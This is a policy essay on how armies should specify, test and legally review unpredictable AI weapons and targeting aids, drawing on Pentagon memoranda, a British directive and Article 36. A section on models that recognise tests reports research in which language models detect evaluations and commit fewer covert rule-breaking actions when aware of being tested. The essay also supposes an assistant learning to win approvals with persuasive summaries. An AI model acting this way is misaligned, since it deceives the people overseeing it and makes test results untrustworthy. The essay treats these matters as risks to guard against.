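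Example B's supplier might offer a second language model to check nominations in place of the officer, and show that it did well on old reports. But two models that learned from similar text may misread a new report in the same way, so the army should keep the officer and use the second model as an extra check. With Example A, testers might meet a requirement for "representative" enemy decoys by using three known types. An enemy will probably build a type they didn't test, so the army should add a team that is free to invent new decoys.

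Both effects are reasons for more safeguards, but an army that kept adding them would never field anything. It can save time on the predictable parts of a system. Example A's battery and warhead should behave as they did in tests, so the army can reasonably accept another service's results for those and concentrate on the recogniser. It can also narrow the system's operating limits until the existing tests cover them.

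### The counter-drone memorandum

The American counter-drone memorandum of autumn 2026 tries to separate useful checks from useless ones. Some of the obstacles were plainly useless. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found more than 20 department documents on using counter-drone systems within the United States and its territories, some of which contradicted each other.

Hegseth signed the memorandum, *Accelerating Employment of Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems to Protect American Airspace Sovereignty*, on 28 September, and the Pentagon released it on 2 October. According to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer carried, the memorandum doesn't change the rules on when forces may use counter-drone systems or authorise compromises to public or troop safety. It eases several other rules, and some of these changes are much easier to defend than others.

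**Delay counts as an operational risk.** The people who review and approve requests must treat delay as a danger in itself. Speed is a legitimate purpose, and reviewers who will get the blame for an accident, but not for a late jammer, tend to neglect it. Counting the cost of delay doesn't always favour skipping a review, however. Suppose a base expects one harmful drone intrusion every 48 months and a new jammer would stop half of them. A three-month review then costs 3 × 1/48 × 1/2, or about 0.03 intrusions. If the review has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause an equally harmful accident, it prevents 0.1 accidents, about three times what it costs. At a base with a harmful intrusion every month, the same delay would cost 1.5 intrusions, and the commander should get the jammer at once. (These numbers are also invented.)

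Services may not run a second weapons safety review on a system they have already reviewed in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change has introduced a new risk. This rule suits a jammer whose design is frozen, since a second review would add no protection. It works less well for software that learns, because engineers who have retrained a recogniser often can't tell whether the change created a new risk until someone has tested it. Officials should therefore presume that retraining creates a new risk unless tests show otherwise.

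A related principle, according to ExecutiveGov, requires officials to use another service's or agency's approvals and test results to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat. But two bases can face the same drones in very different surroundings. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland Pentagon Shifts Strategy on Drone Threats* reports that in February 2026, near El Paso, Texas, border officers fired a Pentagon laser at metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug-cartel drones. Soon afterwards, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of the city's airport. Tests on an empty desert range would show whether such a laser can burn through a drone, but not whether it is safe to fire near airliners.

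Lawyers should generally finish weapons reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. These reviews are meant to keep unlawful weapons out of service. Ten days may be ample for a familiar type of jammer. For an AI weapon, the deadline is reasonable if "necessary information" includes results from tests in the conditions where the weapon is meant to be used, because the 10 days don't start until the lawyers have those results. If officials treat a supplier's brochure as sufficient, the lawyers will meet the deadline without learning how the weapon behaves.

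Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, avoid extensive legal review, and most of them don't need it. But a sensor that labels a balloon as a drone can lead someone to fire at the balloon, just as Example B can lead an officer to approve a strike on a house. A short review could cover what people will do with the sensor's output.

**Approvers must grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals** when tests point to low or manageable risk. This requirement is the closest match to the expiry date in the procedure above. A base could use a jammer for 90 days while staff finish the paperwork, and the approval would lapse if they found a problem. "Manageable" is vague, though, and if officials renew interim approvals automatically, systems will stay in use on less evidence than an ordinary approval requires.

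Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November. The original had described a deputy general counsel who would coordinate legal help for the drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the new version removes that official, along with a line saying the official would help coordinate a "fielding review". Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which runs the department's counter-drone effort. This changes little if the adviser only forwards the reviews, but if the adviser can ask for revisions first, the reviewing lawyers lose some independence from the people who want to move quickly.

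### Should approvals need reasons too?

Anyone who refuses a counter-drone request must sign a written explanation and send it to the task force. If an approver doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office. The corrected copy also requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The Pentagon's announcement doesn't require a similar explanation for approvals.

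There is a decent argument for this imbalance. Previously, a cautious reviewer could let a request sit without giving a reason, which left the commander with nothing to appeal. With a written denial, the commander knows what the problem is and can fix or challenge it. The task force's spokesperson defended the memorandum by telling Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, that the task force would not accept slow bureaucracy when the threat moves fast.

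But the imbalance also makes approval the easy choice for an official who is busy or unsure. Denials go to a body whose job is to remove delays, and it is likely to see them as obstacles. This may do little harm with a well-understood jammer. With an unpredictable system, the approver makes a bolder claim than someone who denies approval, because the approver is saying that the evidence covers conditions nobody has fully tested. If something then goes wrong, investigators will need to know what the approver relied on.

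Approvals should therefore also require written reasons, with more detail for less predictable systems. For a jammer that another service has already cleared, one line citing the earlier approval and confirming that the jammer will be used in similar surroundings would be enough. For Example A, the approver should state which terrain and weather the tests covered, what remains unknown and when the approval expires. This might take an hour to write, far less than the months Hegseth wants to save.

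Someone outside the department should also read some of the approvals. The FAA is an obvious candidate for counter-drone systems, because it is responsible for civil aviation and gets no credit for fielding jammers quickly. Vincent (2026) reported in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that government agencies agreed in November to protect civilians while dealing with intruding drones. Letting an outsider read the approvals would be one way to keep that agreement.

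### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's 9 January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon goes further than the counter-drone memorandum and contains fewer conditions (Department of War, 2026). It creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy doesn't require the board to identify a requirement's purpose, find a substitute or set an expiry date.

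The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for the board and also receives monthly progress reports on the strategy's flagship AI projects. Project staff therefore don't grant their own waivers, but the under secretary has a strong interest in seeing the projects advance, so the board isn't independent enough to be an outside judge.

The strategy calls for eliminating "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, testing and certification, and contracting. The wording is ambiguous, since a blocker to testing could be a shortage of test ranges, and removing it would allow more tests. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the tests themselves are among the obstacles. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a January speech in which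 Hegseth used similar wording, saying that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks". The autumn memorandum is worded more carefully because it counts *delay* as the risk. Delay always does some harm, but a test that causes delay may prevent something worse.

Elsewhere the strategy requires the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It doesn't define the term, which usually means AI that doesn't quite pursue its users' goals. This requirement is itself a rule in Schauer's sense, and an over-inclusive one. It may be right for a base that drones attack every week, but it is a poor guide to Example B in peacetime, when a month's delay might do little harm and a badly aligned assistant could learn over years to win approvals with persuasive summaries.

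Other provisions discourage particular checks. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's chief digital and AI office must justify the refusal within seven days, but the strategy doesn't require those who agree to a request to justify agreeing. The strategy also aims to have suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. If retesting Example B takes six weeks, the army can't meet that target without cutting back the test or fielding the model before the test is finished. Running a fixed set of old reports through each new model overnight might acceptably replace part of the retest, but the people who must meet the target shouldn't decide whether it does.

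The board can't waive the 1983 law on operational testing or the AI requirements in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, points out that these requirements are binding and include cybersecurity frameworks and cross-functional assessment teams. Much of the rest of the rulebook is departmental policy, including Directive 3000.09, which has its own waiver procedure.

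### Purpose as an excuse

A sceptic could object that any procedure based on purpose gives officials a respectable excuse for avoiding inconvenient rules. The people who find a rule pointless are usually those it restrains. The project manager and the contractor who jointly ran the Sergeant York's smaller reliability test, for example, could have claimed that it served the same purpose as the cancelled one. On Schauer's account, rules are useful partly because they take decisions away from people who are likely to decide badly. A rule can't do that if those people may depart from it whenever they think its purpose doesn't apply.

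Following a rule's wording doesn't prevent excuses, though. The early test office sent Congress reports that repeated the services' own documents, and Example B's officer can approve 200 targets a shift without checking any of them properly. In both cases, everyone can claim to have followed the rule. That claim is harder to make when an official has to state the rule's purpose.

A programme can also always do more than a rule requires, but it can't substitute something else on its own authority. Under this procedure, the Army could not have replaced the Sergeant York's reliability test with a joint one unless an independent tester had agreed. GAO could have checked the written record, and the expiry date would have forced the Army to reconsider the change before buying more guns.

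This reply depends on the judge's independence, which is hard to secure inside one department. The testers, lawyers and programme managers ultimately answer to the same defence secretary, and a secretary who wants speed can replace a judge who keeps refusing. Independent judges are also scarce, so they could have little time for each proposed substitute if there are many.

An army can reduce both problems by allowing no substitutes for a few rules. The best candidates are rules that exist because programmes can't be trusted to judge themselves, such as independent operational testing, since a programme that argues its way out of one is doing what the rule was meant to prevent. This will sometimes waste time, as the Javelin's retest arguably did. Schauer accepts such drawbacks as a consequence of having rules at all, and here they are fairly small because the army can still freely replace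 requirements such as paint reviews and part numbers.

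## Writing requirements and tests for behaviour that cannot be fully specified

Once an army knows which rules apply to Example A, it has to specify what the munition must do. Nobody can list every vehicle, shadow and camouflage net it might meet and give the correct response to each. A longer specification wouldn't solve this, as the Sergeant York gun showed. But the buyer can specify where the munition may operate, what it must never do, how often it may be wrong, how it behaves outside its limits, and what the operator can see and stop.

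In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for civilian government software. The buyer starts with a principle such as human control, turns it into a requirement about how people and software interact, and then writes a clause for the tender. Some clauses set a minimum, some help the buyer compare bids, and some state what the software must pass before the buyer accepts it. In their example, an operator can override every recommendation, and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

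Abbasi and colleagues have not yet tried the scheme on real purchases. Its acceptance clauses should still help a military buyer, because a buyer who writes one has to decide how to check the supplier's promise. They also warn that a supplier can provide an override that works but that nobody has time to use, so acceptance tests should put operators under realistic pressure.

### Sample requirements

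The requirements below use invented numbers. Those for Example A assume that the army has kept the abort link.

| Kind of requirement | Example A (loitering munition) | Example B (targeting assistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Search only the square set at launch, for at most 30 minutes, in daylight, over open ground without snow | Use only reports from listed sources, in tested languages and less than 72 hours old; nominate only approved types of target |
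| Forbidden outcomes | Never attack outside the square, after the time limit or after a valid abort command | Never send a nomination to a strike unit without a recorded approval; never nominate a site on the no-strike list; never open a database outside the access list |
| Highest error rates, with 95% confidence | Attacks on civilians: 0.1%. Attacks on friendly vehicles: 0.1%. Attacks on decoys and wrecks: 10%. Real targets missed: 30% | Nominations of civilian sites: 0.1%. Nominations that the cited report doesn't support: 0.5%. Real targets missed: 20%. Nominations that change when an officer rewords the request: 2% |
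| Behaviour outside the limits | On detecting snow, or after losing its position for 5 seconds, stop attacking, fly to a preset safe point and disarm | If the reports don't support enough targets, return fewer nominations, or none, and give the reason |
| What the operator can see and stop | Show the target at least 10 seconds before impact; obey an abort until 3 seconds before impact; transmit the image and software version before impact | Show the original report beside the summary, with its age and any conflicting report; make rejecting as quick as approving; let any officer pause the whole queue |

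The forbidden outcomes are all things that ordinary code can block. A short program, separate from the recogniser, can compare the munition's position with the square and refuse to arm the warhead outside it. Engineers can inspect such a program line by line. "Never attack a bus" doesn't belong in that row, because only the recogniser can tell a bus from a tank, and it will sometimes be wrong. A buyer who puts it there has written a requirement that no test can confirm. (Even the boundary check depends on the munition knowing where it is, so testers should try feeding it a false position.)

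An operating limit is useful only if someone can tell when the system has crossed it. If the limit is "no snow", a commander can check the forecast, and the munition can check for snow with its camera. A limit such as "no unfamiliar farm machinery" is useless because the software that would have to give the warning is the same software that fails to recognise the machinery.

The right behaviour outside the limits depends on the weapon. Example A can usually stop attacking with little harm. A Phalanx gun that stopped firing whenever its radar picture looked unusual could let a missile hit the ship, so its designers might make it hand control back to the crew instead.

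### Errors out of how many?

Suppose the square contains 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are tanks. The recogniser finds nine of the tanks and mistakes ten of the other 990 vehicles for tanks. It has classified 98.9 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but a recogniser that never found a target would score 99 per cent, and ten of the 19 vehicles this one would attack are not tanks.

DoD (2024), the Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls the first figure *accuracy* and requires test plans to include other measures. *Precision* is the share of the system's positive identifications that are correct, here 9 out of 19, or 47 per cent. *Recall* is the share of real targets the system finds, here 90 per cent.

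Precision also depends on where the army uses the weapon. If half of the 1,000 vehicles were tanks, the same recogniser would be right in about 99 per cent of its attacks. The requirement should therefore state the mix of vehicles it assumes. It should also distinguish between kinds of mistake, because a wasted shot at a wooden decoy lowers precision as much as an attack on a bus.

The acceptable error rate should be based on the number of mistakes it would allow. At 200 nominations a shift and one shift a day, Example B produces 73,000 nominations a year. An error rate of 1 per cent would put 730 civilian sites in front of officers, who would have to catch them all. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still put 73 in front of them, and a commander might reasonably demand a lower rate or fewer nominations. Whoever accepts the figure should sign for it, since no engineer can calculate how many such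 mistakes are tolerable.

### What a clean test proves

Testers often want to know what they can conclude if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of trials and the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the chance of another. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

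(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. At 50 trials a day, these tests take 6 and 60 days respectively. If the supplier updates the software every fortnight, testers can complete only 700 trials on each version, which support a claim of below about 0.43 per cent if none fails. They therefore cannot test any version to the standard in the table before it is replaced.

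A system that meets the requirement can also easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05 per cent, half the maximum allowed, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate would need to be nearly 30 times lower than the maximum. Allowing one failure might be fairer, but testers would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

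This makes it tempting to explain failures away afterwards, so the test plan has to state before the first flight whether, for example, an attack on a burnt-out tank counts as a failure. The plan should also limit retries. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a 300-trial test by luck. If the supplier can make a trivial change and try again, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40 per cent. The report to decision-makers should include every attempt.

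The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Three thousand clean flights in summer do not bound the error rate over snow. If 300 of the 3,000 flights were over snow, they would support a bound of 1 per cent there, ten times the bound for the whole set. Testers would need 15,000 trials, or 300 days, to show a bound of 0.1 per cent in each of five kinds of terrain.

The trials must also be independent. A supplier who photographs 30 tanks from 100 angles each has 3,000 pictures, but if the recogniser tends to succeed or fail on all the pictures of a given tank, the pictures count as little more than 30 trials. The bound would then be about 10 per cent. In Example B, 3,000 reports from one campaign may share authors, place names and abbreviations, and so provide little evidence of how the system will perform in the next campaign.

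### Other sources of evidence

Since no affordable test can establish every rate in every condition, a buyer needs other kinds of evidence, and each has a different weakness.

DoD's manual requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the data used in development. It should include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Each time testers tell the developers which cases the system got wrong, the set becomes a weaker test, because the next version can improve on those cases without improving elsewhere. Under the manual, the set is therefore expected to grow. Even then, running a new version on the set can't establish how it handles an enemy tactic too recent to be included.

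The manual also recommends *combinatorial testing*, which looks for failures caused by combinations of conditions. Suppose Example A's performance depends on ten factors, such as season, viewing angle and camouflage, and each has three settings. Trying every combination would take 59,049 tests, but a well-chosen set of fewer than 20 can include every pair of settings. Such a set could have exposed the errors in Kwik's drone case, which a clothing pattern caused from only one angle, if the testers had listed both pattern and angle as factors. But each pair may occur only once or twice, so the method finds faults without measuring how often they occur.

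**Simulation** lets testers stage thousands of engagements, including ones too rare or dangerous to try with real vehicles. Its results depend on how well the simulator matches the world. Engineers can check this by recording the simulator's predictions for the next 50 real flights beforehand, then comparing them with what happens. If the simulator predicts successes well but misses the failures, its runs shouldn't count towards the 3,000 trials.

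Adversarial testers try to make the system fail. DoD's manual requires tests of survivability and lethality to cover attacks such as poisoned training data and deceptive inputs. If the testers succeed, they have shown that a weakness exists, and engineers can try to fix it. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the testers' skill, time and access. Evaluators also cannot combine the results with the ordinary error rate, because the testers chose the hardest cases they could find.

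**Staged fielding** uses the system in real conditions while limiting the harm it can do. Example B could run for a month beside human analysts without anyone acting on its nominations, producing 3,000 realistic trials in 15 shifts. Checking which nominations were right would take longer, at 3,000 hours if an analyst needs an hour for each. Example A's camera and software could fly first on a reusable aircraft without a warhead, then on armed flights over empty desert, and only later in places where civilians might appear.

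Run-time limits cap the harm an unknown error can do, though they don't prove anything about the error rate. If Example B's nominations suddenly double, or cluster in one neighbourhood, the software can pause the queue until somebody investigates. Under DoD's manual, testers should support automatic alerts, systems that disengage the software, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The programme must also decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. These measures need testing too, because an army that has never practised returning to the previous version may find out during a crisis that the old one can't read the new data.

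The manual covers mainly supervised learning, in which engineers train a system on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, with an update promised for when test methods mature. It therefore suits Example A's recogniser but does not cover Example B. A buyer can still use withheld data and retest triggers for Example B, but must work out how to sample requests that officers can word however they like.

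### Models that recognise tests

All these methods depend on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only then. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. The models did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on ordinary chats.

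A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that this happens in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of covert actions in one model, o3, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

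Neither study involved a military system, and an image recogniser like Example A's has no comparable ability to tell that it is being tested, though it may perform unusually well on a familiar test range. Example B is more exposed to this problem. Suppose it recognises 80 per cent of test cases as tests and makes no mistakes on those, but errs 2 per cent of the time on everything else. Testers would measure an error rate of 0.4 per cent, while officers using the system would encounter a rate of 2 per cent. More trials would only make the testers more confident in the wrong figure.

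Running the assistant beside human analysts is a better check than an examination that is obviously a test, because the requests and reports are real. Testers can also plant cases with known answers among the live reports, provided separate software stops any resulting nomination from reaching a strike unit. If audits of real use find a clearly higher error rate than the formal test did, the army should base its decisions on the audits.

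### The Software Acquisition Pathway

Good requirements have little effect if they are left out of the documents that officials must approve. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines this problem in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. A programme on the pathway first writes its plans, including strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support. It then develops and delivers the software in repeated cycles.

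The method, called policy scenario analysis, applies the rules to an imaginary programme to see what they would require its staff to do. Lugo and Davis invented two programmes. "Targeting AI" combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and has to work near the front with poor communications. The other plans fuel-efficient flights using conventional software. Comparing the two helped separate problems specific to AI from vagueness that affects all software.

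They followed both programmes through the planning phase and examined five concerns. For each concern, they rated the guidance *explicit* if it contained a direct instruction, responsibility, trigger or required content, *partial* if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and *absent* if it contained nothing useful. The ratings cover the pathway's core instruction together with related policies and supplementary AI guidance.

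| Concern | Rating for Targeting AI | What Lugo and Davis found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Required content on where training data came from, how good its labels are and which version is in use |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | Full inclusion of the AI test guidance in the core instruction |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model, software and settings |
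| Management after fielding | Partial | Triggers for detecting declining performance, retraining and new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document, review gate or standard criterion for checking it |

The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner on all five. The planner's operators check a transparent calculation against known inputs, whereas Targeting AI's operators must notice when a probabilistic system is operating outside its expected conditions and be able to override it.

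The result on oversight matters most for the requirements above. The Pentagon's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy cover accountability, limits on use and human control. But the pathway doesn't require an oversight plan, and there is no fixed review before development begins to check that human oversight works technically. A programme could therefore meet every requirement of the planning phase without showing that anyone can stop the system.

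One of the two authors assigned all the ratings, because the other lacked the necessary experience of defence acquisition, and the paper describes the results as structured judgements. Another analyst might have been stricter about testing, which was rated "explicit" only because of supplementary guidance that a programme office may overlook. The study also examined rules rather than real programmes, so it can't establish how often offices fill the gaps themselves. Its main finding is easier to verify, since anyone can check whether the pathway's instruction requires an oversight document.

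Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the pathway, with an annex on data, required triggers for retraining and reapproval, and mandatory content on human oversight. Buyers don't have to wait for this route, because the pathway already requires a test strategy. The buyer in Example B can add the last row of the sample requirements to that strategy, with an acceptance test in which tired officers have to find and reject bad nominations, so that the official who approves the strategy at least has to read the requirement.

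### Britain's directive and the SIPRI findings

Britain has a mandatory document of this sort in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024 that applies to all defence projects that include AI. According to Goussac and Boulanin, each command and component organisation responded by nominating a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who has to make sure that the command or organisation has suitable processes for applying the ministry's AI principles. An official who finds that a project has no plan for human oversight can therefore take the problem to a named person.

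But the directive is only loosely connected to the buying process. Under a procurement model adopted in 2024, the ministry aims to deliver equipment within five years and digital programmes within three. It normally fields a basic version quickly and improves it with experience. Goussac and Boulanin found that the model includes expert checks at the start of a programme, but they found no explanation of how commitments on responsible AI enter procurement. Britain and the United States therefore have similar gaps, though Britain's directive gives its officials more to build on.

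In November 2025 the ministry also began a pilot "AI Model Arena", which compares suppliers' models against defence benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This could help a buyer choose a model for Example B, but it wouldn't replace testing the whole assistant with real reports and officers.

Goussac and Boulanin drew on policy documents, interviews and a closed workshop to identify what responsible procurement requires of any state. Buyers should ask whether they need AI or whether something simpler would do. They need their own means of testing a supplier's claims, in-house or through a trusted third party. They should also make clear who is responsible for each procurement decision. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states apply their AI commitments when they speed up procurement. Ukrainian units, for example, can choose from more than 1,000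 products on Brave1, a government marketplace. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public.

The study recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test methods. Suppliers could then design for these requirements from the start. Publishing everything would also help the enemy, for example by revealing that Example A may not attack over snow. An army could publish the kinds of requirement and the test methods while keeping the operating limits and exact rates secret.

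### Software written by AI

AI can also introduce unpredictability by writing the code of an otherwise conventional system. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Pentagon under its new name, the Department of War, took effect on 8 September 2026 and sets rules for this. It treats code from an AI tool as "unverified input" and requires:

- the same or similar review and security testing as for code that people write;
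- human review and approval of AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety;
- approved tools, whose suppliers guarantee that they won't use government data or prompts to train outside models;
- a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test the software.

These rules apply to the code that prevents the forbidden outcomes in the sample requirements. The code that keeps Example A inside its square is critical to safety, so a person must approve any change that an AI tool makes to it. The instruction also covers AI-generated tests, but it doesn't require different people or tools to produce the code and the tests. A buyer should add that requirement, because if one model writes both the boundary check and its test, and misunderstands the boundary, the faulty code may pass.

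The instruction also makes developers fully accountable for code that AI generates. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, interpreted this to mean that staff could be "on the hook" if things go badly. That is fair if they have time to review the code, but a developer who must approve thousands of lines a day is in much the same position as Example B's officer. Some reviewers do seem to check the code critically. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that teams at a US Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. The figure comes from the centre's own software lead and doesn't measure how many faults remain in the code they accept.

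For software that contains AI, the instruction fills part of the gap that Lugo and Davis found. Each part of the department must set measurable performance benchmarks for an AI capability, check them before deployment and monitor them afterwards. But the rules on AI don't specify how far performance may fall before someone must retest or withdraw the system, so the programme must set that threshold itself.

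### The test office since 2025

The Pentagon now has fewer independent staff to check any of this. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its operational test office, which Congress created in 1983, from 94 people to 46 and ended the office's contractor support. His memo cited an internal review that found the office had redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

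Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly. Hegseth's case would be strong if the lost staff mostly repeated the work of the services' own testers. GAO's 1997 study suggests that the office did more than repeat that work. The study is old, but it is more specific than a general finding of redundancy.

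The office keeps its legal duty to report independently. Under the September 2026 instruction, it must also have testers plan early, observe development and accept automated test results, security scans and data from use as evidence, if these are valid and realistic enough. This could save a lot of repeated testing, but much of the evidence will come from systems that the developers run. DoW's instruction provides some protection by requiring testers to evaluate shared data separately for developmental and operational purposes. However, a separate evaluation can't reveal a failure that the developer's software never recorded.

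Frequent updates make the shortage of staff worse. If the office oversaw 100 AI programmes and each released a new version every fortnight, it would receive 50 versions a week, slightly more than one for every person on its staff. It would have to examine a sample and rely on others for the rest. The office is also responsible for the 2024 manual, which won't cover systems like Example B until the office extends it to generative AI. Until then, the buyer of such an assistant should find an independent tester, perhaps from another service, before the supplier delivers the first version.

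## Getting legal and senior approval, and renewing it after changes

Even if a weapon tests well, lawyers must decide whether forces may use it before it enters service. Some American autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior Pentagon officials. Both groups depend on the testers, because they can't judge a weapon whose behaviour nobody has measured.

### The Article 36 review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any party to the protocol that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts while engineers can still change the design. It also covers purchases from abroad, so if Britain bought Example A from an American company, British lawyers would have to review it even if American lawyers had already approved it.

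The protocol lets each state choose its own review procedure. British military lawyers carry out reviews at a Ministry of Defence centre for concepts and doctrine, while Sweden has a delegation that includes medical and technical experts. Many parties to the protocol have no known procedure, and governments rarely publish the conclusions of their reviews.

A reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, since soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully, and asks:

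1. Does a treaty or customary rule ban or restrict this type of weapon, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers?
2. Would it cause injury or suffering that serves no military purpose?
3. Can its users aim it at a particular military objective and limit its effects as the law requires?
4. Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

Some reviewers also consider "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", but lawyers disagree about whether these can make a weapon unlawful when no other rule does.

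Most of this is routine for Example A. No treaty bans loitering munitions, and the reviewer can use data on similar warheads to answer the questions about injury and the environment. Whether users can aim it depends on the recogniser. The reviewer needs the recogniser's rate for each kind of error, the conditions in which testers measured those rates, and a description of what the munition does outside its limits. A review doesn't normally decide whether a particular attack would be proportionate, because that depends on the circumstances at the time. But Example A's commander has to make that judgement up to half an hour before the strike, so the reviewer should also check that the army will give commanders enough information to make it.

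Suppose the testers have no figures for snow. The lawyer knows the rule but can't apply it, because it concerns the weapon's effects and nobody knows what those are in snow. The lawyer can ask for winter tests, refuse to clear the weapon, or clear it only for the conditions that the testers covered. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows a conditional answer, such as "lawful over open ground without snow", which leaves other conditions undecided. The army must then copy the condition into the commander's operating limits, since few commanders will read the legal file.

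The law doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so a reviewer who relied on a rate of 0.1 per cent for attacks on civilians should state that figure in the opinion. If field results later suggest a rate of 1 per cent, it will be clear that the opinion no longer holds.

### States outside the protocol, and software that only advises

The Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted Additional Protocol I. The requirement comes from the department's own policy rather than the protocol, and lawyers in the service buying the weapon usually conduct the reviews. Directive 3000.09, as reproduced by AGORA, requires reviews of both purchases and modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the reviews must address all applicable domestic and international law. The ICRC argues that every state needs such reviews because a government that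 never examines its weapons can't know whether it is obeying the law that already binds it.

It is harder to say whether Article 36 requires legal review of decision-support systems. It covers any "means or method of warfare", and Example B arguably changes an army's method of choosing targets. But maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts influence attacks too, and lawyers can't review all of them. A workable limit would be to review software only if a different output would usually change who gets attacked. That would include Example B, which can have this effect 200 times a shift, but exclude weather forecasts, which rarely do.

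American practice is narrower. The duty to review covers only weapons, and the counter-drone memorandum exempts passive sensors from extensive review for that reason. A service could still choose to have its lawyers examine Example B. The lawyers would need to know how often it nominates civilian sites and how many of those nominations officers catch, because the lawfulness of the resulting strikes depends on both.

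### Which weapons need the senior review

Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of every autonomous weapon that isn't exempt. This is in addition to the tests and reviews that every American weapon needs, according to the website of DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme. The directive doesn't give reasons for the exemptions, but most of the reasons are easy to guess.

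| Type of weapon | Senior review? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode intended to be autonomous | No | An operator selects each target or specific group |
| Operator-supervised, defending a staffed base or crewed platform against sudden or massed attack by materiel targets | No | Attacks come too fast for separate approvals, and an operator can step in |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets | No | Similar, but the attack need not be sudden or massed |
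| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force on materiel targets, such as jamming a radar | No | A mistake is less likely to kill |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding | A mistake could kill, and no exemption limits the weapon's use |

"Materiel" means equipment, but equipment often has people in it. An uncrewed patrol vessel that fires on approaching motorboats under an operator's supervision might be exempt from the review, even though one of the boats could be carrying a fishing crew. A service that relies on this exemption for such a vessel should check carefully who else uses the water.

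Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive leaves out cyber capabilities because other policies already governed them.

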